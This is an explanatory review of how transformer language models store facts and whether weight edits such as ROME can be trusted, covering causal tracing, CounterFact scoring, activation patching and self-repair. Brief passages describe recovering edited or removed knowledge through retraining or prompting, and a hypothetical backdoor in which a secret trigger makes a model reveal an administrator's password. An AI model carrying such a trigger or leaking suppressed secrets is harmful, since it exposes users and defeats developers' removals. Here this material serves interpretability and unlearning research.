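# Locating facts inside transformer language models, and whether edits can be trusted without knowing the location

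## How a language model produces a fact, and what it means to edit one

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. After training on large amounts of text, it can complete many factual statements. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Seattle". This ability comes from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to find which weights hold a particular fact, and to change the fact by rewriting a few of them. Changing facts this way is called model editing or knowledge editing.

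Some argue that an edit of this kind should be trusted only if researchers know where the model stored the fact. Most of the evidence on this comes from open models with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, or weights, mainly GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). The findings may not apply to far larger commercial systems.

### From the prompt to "Seattle"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The Space Needle prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) has nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. The model looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The model then passes the nine vectors, one per position, through a stack of layers (48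 in GPT-2 XL).

A layer does not replace these vectors. It adds something to each of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running vector at a position the name residual stream: at any depth it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever one layer has added stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for one position as

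h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(l) is the output of its MLP part.

Attention moves information between positions through several heads that run in parallel. For a given position, each head computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by its own matrix and adds the result to the stream. At "le", a head can draw on "Space" and "Need", so the vector there can come to represent the whole tower. At "of", a head can draw on "le".

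An attention head cannot draw on later positions, so the vector at "le", the end of "Space Needle", cannot contain anything from "is in the city of". If the model starts to recall things about the Space Needle there, it does so without any information from the later words, which show that the answer should be a city.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) is the usual candidate for the place where facts are stored. It processes each position separately. Meng and colleagues write it as

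m(l) = W_proj σ( W_fc γ( a(l) + h(l−1) ) )

Reading the formula from the inside out, γ first rescales the incoming vector to a standard size. The matrix W_fc turns it into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, whose entries are the layer's neurons. The function σ acts on each neuron separately and brings most negative values to about zero. The matrix W_proj then returns the list to the width of the residual stream. (GPT-J runs attention and MLP side by side, so in its formula the a(l) inside the bracket drops out. Other papers call the two matrices W_in and W_out, or W_up and W_down.) *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent description, in which each neuron has one vector in the output matrix and the MLP adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A pattern in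 the input thus switches on a stored output, which is why so many researchers have looked for facts in the MLP.

After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from only one of the nine vectors. It uses the one at the final position, "of", which is the only position with access to the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. An unembedding matrix converts this vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Hase and colleagues recorded a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle".

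Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit for "Seattle" is also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the embedding. Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix at an intermediate layer to see which tokens score highest there. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) did this in *KnowledgeDebugger*, using GPT-2 XL and the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". No token connected with South Africa reached the top ten until layer 39, where "Cape" appeared, and "South" moved into first place at layer 42.

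The information may well be present earlier in a form that the unembedding matrix does not decode. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property, such as the country a city is in, from the activations at one point in the network. Meng and colleagues note that a probe's success can have little to do with the network's behaviour, because information may be readable at a point where the model does not use it.

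The vectors described above are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. W_fc, W_proj and the other matrices are weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. A lasting fact must therefore depend on the weights, yet many methods of locating facts examine activations. Causal tracing, for example, garbles the subject's name, then restores some of the original activations and measures which ones bring back the right answer.

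### What a fact triple leaves out

Studies of editing nearly always write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object. This format is convenient because it is easy to turn into a test with one expected answer, but much of what people mean by a fact does not fit it.

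Some relations have several correct objects. The Roman Empire lay in both Europe and Asia, and Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SetKE*, warn that an edit from "Europe" to "Africa" may turn both answers into "Africa". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, kept only questions with a single or primary answer, such as the capital of a country, which avoids this problem.

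Facts also change, and a triple doesn't include a date. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Beyoncé's latest album. The answer was *Cowboy Carter* at the time, but that triple would become false when she released another album.

The hardest omission is which other facts should change. If the Space Needle is in London, it is also in England, and Seattle has lost a landmark. But an instruction to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" leaves open whether somebody moved the tower or it always stood there, and it comes with no source or evidence that might settle the question. Hase and colleagues give a starker case, in which a model must accept that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and nobody can say what probability the edited model should give to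 "American" as Obama's nationality. Philosophers have worked on this problem, known as belief revision, for decades without agreeing on a solution, so it is not only an engineering problem.

Meng and colleagues found that when they edited a triple, even the same fact stated in reverse did not change. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits.

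### What an edit is, and why anyone makes one

An edit replaces (s, r, o) with (s, r, o*), where o* is the new object. It changes the model's weights from θ to θ* so that the model answers prompts about s and r with o*. In practice, as Hase and colleagues observed in their 2024 critique, the procedure changes the output for one prompt from an unwanted string to a wanted one. Whether this counts as a change in knowledge depends on how the edited model answers other prompts.

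To edit a fact, locate-then-edit methods use a localization procedure to pick a site in the network, then rewrite the weights there. The best known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters a single W_proj matrix. Other methods train a second network to propose the weight changes, attach extra parameters to the model, or leave the model unchanged and store new facts in an external memory that the model reads from.

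People usually edit weights to avoid the expense of retraining. Retraining a large model to update its knowledge is prohibitively expensive, according to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), whereas Meng and colleagues made a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL in about two seconds on one graphics processor. People hope to use edits to correct mistakes, keep up with events and remove sensitive information.

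The case for editing weights has weakened for the first two purposes. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared weight-editing methods with a simple baseline that looks up the new fact in a text store and gives it to the model along with the question. The baseline did better in every condition tested, and the weight edits consistently damaged the models' core abilities. Looking up facts adds work to each query, which an edited model avoids. It also leaves the old fact in the weights, so it doesn't help a developer who must remove private information before releasing a model. Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them.

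### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues built the standard test set, CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement that the edit must install. For example, one record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Using false replacements makes the test harder, because earlier benchmarks often used replacements to which the model already assigned a high probability, so a small change to the model was enough.

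| Kind of prompt | Example from the record | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| Paraphrase | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
| Neighborhood | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | Ankara |
| Generation | Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by | Text that suits Glasgow |

A record has two paraphrases and ten neighborhood prompts. The neighborhood prompts are about other subjects that share the true object, here Turkish organisations based in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose these subjects because they lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal space, where an imprecise edit is most likely to change other answers. Success on the edited prompt is called efficacy or reliability, success on paraphrases is called generalization, and leaving answers about other subjects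 unchanged is called specificity or locality. Ren and colleagues add portability, which covers aliases, reversed relations and further consequences of the new fact, and they complain that many studies skip it.

CounterFact also has flaws. Unedited GPT-2 XL already assigns the false object a higher probability than the true one in about 22 percent of cases, so some edits overwrite a fact that the model never had. Hase and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by keeping only facts that GPT-J completed correctly, which left 652 from a tenth of the dataset. The dataset also has the problem of multiple answers. Among 10,000 triples, Wei and colleagues counted 315 that shared a subject and relation with another triple but had a different object.

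The older zsRE dataset (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions with true answers. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58, a tank, was commissioned, the answer 1958, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. Randomly chosen questions like this last one detect damage poorly. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent, while the success rate on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts fell from 78.1 to 40.4 percent.

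Ten neighbors are a small sample of the facts an edit might damage. Zhang and colleagues taught false facts to four models of 2 to 31 billion parameters, then retested questions up to five links away in a graph of 432,562 facts. Even where the entities' names had little in common, about 35 percent of previously correct answers became wrong. The researchers fine-tuned the models on hundreds of question-answer pairs, so the figure does not apply to a targeted edit such as ROME, but it shows that damage can spread beyond the nearest subjects.

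Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the new object ends up more probable than the old one. That is a low bar: "Glasgow" at 0.06 beats "Ankara" at 0.05. Hase and colleagues therefore use a rewrite score, which measures the rise in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest rise possible:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Suppose "Glasgow" has a probability of 0.01 before the edit and 0.80 after it. The score is 0.79 / 0.99, or about 0.80. If the probability had started at 0.40 instead, the score would be 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67, because the edit would have closed less of the gap between the starting probability and 1. The weak success just mentioned, from 0.01 to 0.06, scores only about 0.05.

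The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts and averages the results. For neighbors the aim is no change at all, so the score starts at 1 and falls as the new object's probability moves in either direction:

neighborhood score = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

If the edit raises the probability of "Glasgow" as the home of the Turkish Historical Society from 0.01 to 0.30, the neighborhood score is 1 − 0.29 / 0.99, or about 0.71.

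All these scores depend only on output probabilities, so two edits at different layers score the same if they produce the same probabilities. A model can also have a high rewrite score for "Glasgow" while its weights still encode "Ankara".

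## The argument that an edit can be trusted only if the storage site is known

If a model can answer "Glasgow" while its weights still encode "Ankara", a high score is a weak reason to trust an edit. One response is to withhold trust until somebody knows where the model stored the old fact. No single paper sets out the whole argument for this position, so the version here is reconstructed from claims that different researchers have made for different purposes.

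1. A fact sits in a limited, identifiable set of the model's parameters.
2. Present methods find that set.
3. Editing that set changes the fact more completely, and with less damage, than an equal edit elsewhere.
4. Tests of output alone cannot tell a replaced fact from a suppressed one, because the possible questions are unlimited.

Therefore nobody should trust an edit without knowing where the model stored the fact.

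Premises 1 to 3 are about making a good edit, and premise 4 is about recognizing one. The argument needs premise 4 to conclude that an edit cannot be trusted without knowing the storage site. If output tests could reliably identify good edits, a researcher could try edits anywhere in the model and trust the ones that passed.

### What a trustworthy edit has to do

Trusting an edit means having good grounds to expect that it will meet four conditions. The table shows how the CounterFact edit that changes Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow could fail each one.

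| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The edit holds across phrasings and answer formats | The model completes the sentence with "Glasgow" but picks "Ankara" in a multiple-choice question |
| It carries over to consequences | The model names Glasgow as the city but still puts the university in Turkey |
| It spares other knowledge | The model also moves the Turkish Historical Society to Glasgow |
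| Nobody can easily undo it | A little retraining on other edited facts brings "Ankara" back |

An edit can meet some of these conditions and fail the rest, so anyone who claims that knowing the location makes edits "better" needs to specify which conditions they mean.

These conditions overlap with the field's usual criteria, but Benz and colleagues also ask that an edit stay within a small subset of the parameters. That describes the size of an edit, not its effects, and a small edit can still be in the wrong place. Their criteria leave out whether someone could reverse the edit, which matters most to people who worry about suppression.

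### Where the premises come from

The claim that facts have identifiable sites is older than ROME. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, first released by Dai and colleagues in 2021, linked specific facts to particular neurons. According to Hase and colleagues, Dai's group checked the match by adjusting those neurons' activations to amplify or suppress the fact. Meng and colleagues then reported evidence that factual associations correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations", but they did not argue that trust in an edit depends on finding the site.

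Methods descended from ROME assume more than premise 1 requires. According to *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), they generally assume that an editor can change knowledge through one layer or a few neighboring layers. But a fact might depend on a small number of weights scattered across the network. Premise 1 would then be true, but an editor working on one layer would miss most of those weights.

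Premise 2 is hard to assess until someone specifies what counts as finding the set. It could mean finding a layer where a probe can read the fact from the activations, where restoring the activations brings back the right answer, or where changing the weights changes the answer. These tests may pick out different layers. Only the last changes weights, and it shows that an edit works at that layer but does not by itself show that the model stored the fact there.

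Hase and colleagues stated the idea behind premise 3 most plainly, to test it. They wrote that the link between localization and editing rests on the reasonable assumption that an editor should first trace a behavior to a component and then edit that component. They found that causal tracing did not predict where edits succeed, which counts against the assumption for that method.

A more specific argument for premise 3 starts from the order in which a model recalls a fact. In the lookup stage, MLP layers enrich the subject's representation with its attributes. In the extraction stage, later components move the requested attribute to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) expected that methods measuring only effects on the output would tend to select the extraction components, which many facts share. An edit there might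 change the answer but leave the old attribute in the residual stream, where an adversary could find another way to extract it. They therefore proposed editing the MLP layers that perform the lookup. On this view, an editor needs to know what a component does as well as how strongly it affects the answer.

A fair test of premise 3 must control for the number of weights changed, because changing more weights may produce a more thorough edit wherever they are. Guo and colleagues therefore gave their main localized sets the same number of parameters. They also included randomly chosen MLPs to check whether any MLP would work.

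### Why output tests might not be enough

The clearest support for premise 4 comes from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models by Barez, Wu and colleagues. They point out that two models can compute the same outputs in very different ways. They argue that behavioral tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A single answer of "Ankara" would prove that the old fact survives, but the fact could survive even if a thousand questions failed to bring it out.

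Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large set, and the edited model never gives the old answer. The researcher can then be 95 percent confident that the model would give the old answer to fewer than about 0.3 percent of the prompts in that set. At that rate, the old answer could still appear up to about 3,000 times in a million prompts. The estimate does not cover kinds of prompts missing from the set, such as questions in another language, or an attacker who searches for a prompt that produces the old answer.

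Even so, the conclusion does not follow from premise 4 alone. Someone who does not know the storage site can do more than test the outputs of the finished edit. In a relearning test, for example, a researcher retrains the edited model on some of the removed facts and checks whether the others return. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) instead trains a mask that switches off some of the edited weights, and counts an edit as reversed if the model again assigns the original object a higher probability than the new one. It then applies the same mask to edits that were not used to train it. Both tests check whether a fact survives by trying to recover it, and neither requires knowing where the model stored it.

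Looking inside a model also has limits. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30 percent of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception because the mechanism lies in the other 70 percent. Similarly, a researcher who finds and changes one place that encodes "Ankara" has not ruled out a second. To support the conclusion, a localization method would have to find every place from which the model could recover the fact, which is much harder than finding one where an edit works.

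### Sufficient, useful or necessary

People who say that location matters may mean one of three claims, which differ in strength. If knowing the location is sufficient, any competent edit at the right site will be trustworthy. If it is useful, edits at the right site will succeed more often, or do less damage, than comparable edits elsewhere. If it is necessary, nobody can have good grounds for trusting an edit without knowing the location.

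Suppose researchers make 100 edits at sites chosen by a localization method and 100 equivalent edits at random sites. After years of use and attack, 90 of the located edits and 60 of the random ones have met all four conditions. Locating the site clearly helped, but it was neither sufficient nor necessary for making a good edit, since ten located edits failed and 60 random ones succeeded.

A defender of the argument can reply that nobody could have told the 60 good random edits from the 40 bad ones at the time. The success rates do not settle this claim, which is about recognizing good edits. If a relearning test could have sorted the good edits from the bad, the defender would be wrong, even though knowing the location raised the success rate by 30 points. If located and random edits had both succeeded 60 times, the location would have been useless for choosing where to edit, but researchers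 might still have needed it to check the result.

Many researchers check a localization method by editing the site it picks and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Hase and colleagues object that this check leaves three questions open: whether edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, whether an edit has to be at that site, and whether that site is the best available. Their own result concerns how useful tracing is for predicting successful edits. It doesn't show that researchers can verify a removal without looking inside the model.

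### Sceptics and surveys

The most extreme sceptics think that a fact has no storage site. In their view, a model stores each fact across so many overlapping weights that looking for a site is a mistake, and an edit only forces a certain output for a certain input. If they are right, premise 1 is false. Anyone who still required a known site could then never trust a weight edit, and would have to retrain the model or keep changeable facts in an external store.

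Hase and colleagues deny only that causal tracing shows where to edit a model. They accept that it shows where the model's representations carry factual information, and they suggest that many layers could store a given fact although only some do. They also think research into models' inner workings will probably improve editing at some point.

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) studies models that send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. It says that locate-then-edit methods at first promised a surgical understanding of parameters, but that later work revealed significant gaps. The paper still links knowledge to MLP layers, but describes the circuits involved as typically spread over many layers. It also lists researchers who advise against further attempts to reverse-engineer language models, including Nanda and colleagues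 (2025). Barez and colleagues cite the same work for a milder position, that practical interventions need not wait for a complete understanding of the model. That position is compatible with wanting to know where a particular fact is stored.

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organizes the field into two steps. Researchers first locate the components responsible for a behavior, which the survey calls diagnosis, and then manipulate them, which it calls intervention. Recommending this order implies that location is useful, but not that edits made in some other way can't be trusted.

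Naseem (2026) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that finding factual knowledge in MLP layers "enables" knowledge editing, and describes such edits as surgical, with possible side effects. "Enables" cannot mean that editing requires locating the fact first, because one of the two papers Naseem cites there, by Mitchell and colleagues (2021), describes a method that trains a second network instead.

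Barez and colleagues come closest to saying that location is necessary, but only for some purposes. They say that verifying the absence of a capability calls for mechanistic analysis, which examines the computations inside the model, and that removing knowledge without degrading the rest of the model may require locating the components that encode it. Yet they call localization a starting point, because a model can hold the same information in several places and a component with a strong effect may be a small part of the mechanism. They ask whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if there were another way to guarantee that a system is safe. They report no agreement on whether such a way will be found, though they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

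### What depends on it when knowledge has to be removed

For an ordinary update, suppression may be good enough. Someone who asks where a company has its headquarters needs the current answer, and is not harmed if the old one remains somewhere in the weights. But leaving the old information there is dangerous when it is a person's home address or instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Hase and colleagues thought that knowing a fact's location might help more with erasing it than with installing a new one, so they tested erasure separately.

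The risk depends on how much access people have to the model. People who use it through a company's website can only send prompts and read the answers. People who download the weights can also read the activations, retrain the model and remove any filter the developer placed around it. Guo and colleagues point to earlier studies in which researchers recovered edited answers from the residual stream or brought back unwanted knowledge with a little retraining. In another study, examples in the prompt reintroduced unwanted knowledge, so even people without the weights may be able to get around a removal.

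Barez and colleagues illustrate ROME with an imaginary web service whose model reveals an administrator's password when a secret trigger comes before the prompt. In the example, causal tracing identifies an MLP layer, and an edit there makes the model end its text instead of printing the password. They describe only the model's response to that one prompt. The password could still be in the weights, so even after an edit at a traced site, the developer doesn't know whether the secret is gone.

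Developers can also keep the material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and nobody has to find a storage site. Barez and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues (2026) did this with text about biological threats. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. But filtering and training are expensive, a model with a search tool may still look the information up, and a developer whose model has already learned the material would have to train a new one.

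## Causal tracing and what its scores measure

The argument for editing only at a known site has a second premise, that current methods can find the site. Much of the work on editing facts relies on causal tracing to find it.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the general technique with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". In a third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer at one token, with its value from the first run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to restore the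 original answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows where copying an activation changes the output.

Causal tracing comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. This method suits neural networks because a researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the model.

### The three runs and the two effects

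Meng and colleagues add noise to the subject rather than swapping it for another one. In the clean run, they give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every vector in the residual stream. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. They draw the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, and repeat the run with ten different samples. The words "is in downtown" still indicate that the answer should be a city, but the noise removes much of the information about what is there. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer, then let the later layers compute as usual.

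Let P_clean, P_corrupted and P_restored be the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs. Then

total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect = P_restored − P_corrupted

The total effect measures how much damage the noise does. The indirect effect measures how much of that damage one clean vector repairs.

In the Space Needle example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. Suppose that restoring one activation raises the probability to 0.600 (an invented figure). The indirect effect is then 0.599. Hase and colleagues divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get a fractional effect:

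fractional effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted) = 0.599 / 0.922 ≈ 0.65

A score of 0 means that restoring the activation had no effect, and 1 means that it brought back the original probability. Dividing by the drop in probability makes facts easier to compare. An indirect effect of 0.10 would be a small part of the drop here, but most of it for a fact whose probability fell from 0.15 to 0.03.

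### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a vector helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers. Nobody doubted that this place would matter, since the model reads its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject, "le" in "Space Needle", in the middle layers. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, a little under half of the total effect. (An appendix puts the restored probability at that layer at 15.0 percent, which would be a gain of only about 6.5 points, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

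They then restored only the outputs of MLP layers, or only the outputs of attention layers.

| Restored activations | Where | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One full vector of the residual stream | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs from ten layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs from ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs from ten layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | about 8 |

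At the subject, the MLP layers had about four times the effect of attention. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

These averages hide much variation between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer at the last subject token for each fact, restoring that one vector raised the probability of the right answer to 19.5 percent on average, a gain of about 11 points, so the best layer cannot always have been layer 15. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually in GPT-J. Many peaked outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor edit, with some peaking at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20.

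### Freezing the MLP layers

Restoring a clean vector could bring back "Seattle" because the vector already contains that information, or because later MLP layers use the vector to retrieve it. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored the clean vector but held that token's MLP outputs at their values from the corrupted run. The vector could still travel up the residual stream, and attention could still read it, but it could not change the output of any later MLP layer at that token.

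Freezing the MLP layers removed the effect of restoring clean vectors in the lowest layers but left most of the effect in higher layers, with the change at around layer 18. Freezing the attention layers instead produced no such pattern. The early vectors therefore seem to work through the later MLP layers that process them, while the vectors above layer 18 already contain most of what those MLP layers add.

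Based on this, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis, that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers and recalled when the model processes the last token of a subject. In their account, these layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorized about it. The outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token of the prompt.

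They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. They based this partly on earlier work in which changing the order of a transformer's layers made little difference to its behavior, although Hase and colleagues note that arbitrary swaps do great damage. If the conjecture is right, causal tracing finds a range of suitable layers rather than a specific location for each fact.

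### From a restored answer to a storage site

Tracing restores activations, but the hypothesis is about weights. Connecting the two requires inferring that the model stores a fact wherever restoring the vector restores the answer.

Restoring the full residual stream vector at layer 15 puts back everything that the layers up to that point have added. A high score shows that enough information had arrived by layer 15, but that information could have come from the weights of any earlier layer. For the same reason, scores from different layers aren't shares of a total. The vectors at layers 15 and 16 might each restore 65 percent of the lost probability, because the second contains nearly everything in the first.

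Restoring only MLP outputs removes some of this ambiguity. But the score would rise if an MLP layer's clean output contained "Seattle", or if it contained a sharper representation of the Space Needle from which a later layer retrieves "Seattle". The freezing experiment suggests that the retrieval is mostly over by layer 18, but it doesn't show which of the MLP layers below did it.

A high score may not involve a stored fact. In Meng and colleagues' trace for the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame". The prediction seems to have depended more on the title than on any stored information about her. In another trace, the prediction that someone plays the piano appears to have come from the word "performing". Other traces contradict the claim that the last token of the subject is decisive. For the maker of Windows Media Player the decisive token was "Windows",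 and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi".

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in activation space, hoping to isolate a single concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model was not using. Suppose one direction differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later layers, perhaps because the MLP's output matrix maps it to zero. Suppose also that a second, unrelated direction would affect the answer but hardly differs between the prompts. When researchers patch along a mixture of the two, the difference in the first direction also shifts the activation along the second, and this shift changes the answer. Causal tracing avoids this problem because it restores whole vectors, but it gives a less precise location.

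### Noise or another subject

Meng and colleagues tested whether their choice of noise mattered. Much weaker noise did too little damage for restoration to be informative. Uniform noise and noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings both gave smaller but usable effects. The pattern stayed much the same when they also corrupted the token after the subject. However, all of these tests used random noise, which produces inputs that do not occur in training.

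Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacing the subject by a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower example. They built a set of 145 pairs of equal-length factual prompts and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. The peak around layer 16 was clear with noise but hardly noticeable with replacement. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. They do not conclude that the noise results are an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise.

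Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks some of the model's machinery as well as hiding the subject. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which the small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier research had identified attention heads that copy the right name, "Mary". On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". When that "John" was replaced with "Mary" instead, the heads worked normally and copied "John". Restoring the heads that steer this copying recovered all of the lost score after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

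If something similar happens in factual recall, part of an indirect effect measures the repair of mechanisms that the noise disrupted. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing the subject with another one, instead of adding noise, wherever a suitable replacement exists. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes another alternative to noise in causal tracing, replacing the subject with a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

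The two forms of corruption also remove different information. Replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum" keeps the information that the subject is a famous European landmark, so a restored activation has to supply only what distinguishes the two. Noise may remove the type of subject as well, and a restored activation can then score well partly because it restores information that many landmarks share.

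### Windows of layers and the choice of score

The figures of 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention come from restoring ten layers at once. Meng and colleagues did this because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, which they took as a sign that information accumulates across layers.

To check how much the window itself contributes, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighboring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. Under the original noise and probability measure, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring them all may block corrupted information that would otherwise pass through unrestored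 layers. Either way, the score applies to the whole window, so rewriting just one matrix at its center is more precise than the measurement supports.

The choice of score also matters. Meng and colleagues measured probability, which does not rise evenly with the logits. With only two possible answers, a gain of two logits can raise a probability from 0.02 to 0.12 or from 0.27 to 0.73, depending on the starting point. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". To compare token positions, they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum at the middle subject tokens.

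| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When researchers corrupted the prompt with noise and scored the result by logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The special role of the last subject token, one of the three parts of the hypothesis, therefore depends partly on the choice of corruption method and score.

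Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the task with John and Mary, swapping the names reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03, too little to stand out. Using the logit difference revealed two such heads, but using probability revealed only one of them.

### Restoring, removing and self-repair

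Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers can also put corrupted activations into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behavior, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary.

Restoring a layer and removing it can give completely different results. Suppose two layers each supply "Seattle" and either is enough. Restoring either one brings the answer back, so both look important, but removing either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. If the model instead needs both layers together, restoring one does nothing, while removing one destroys the answer. For someone who wants to erase a fact, restoring has the advantage that it can reveal backup copies. It can still miss information that works only in combination, unless the researcher happens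 to restore the right parts together.

Removing part of a network to measure its importance has its own problem, because the rest of the network can react. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. For each layer, they calculated how much its output added directly to the logit of the model's leading answer. They then replaced that output with one taken from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, when it should have fallen by at least that much, and by more if later layers depended on the one removed.

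The researchers found two causes of this self-repair. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLP layers, which normally push the leading answer down, pushed it down less. In the middle of the network, these reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit might therefore lower it by only 0.6. Some researchers had attributed such self-repair to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but this model had been trained without it.

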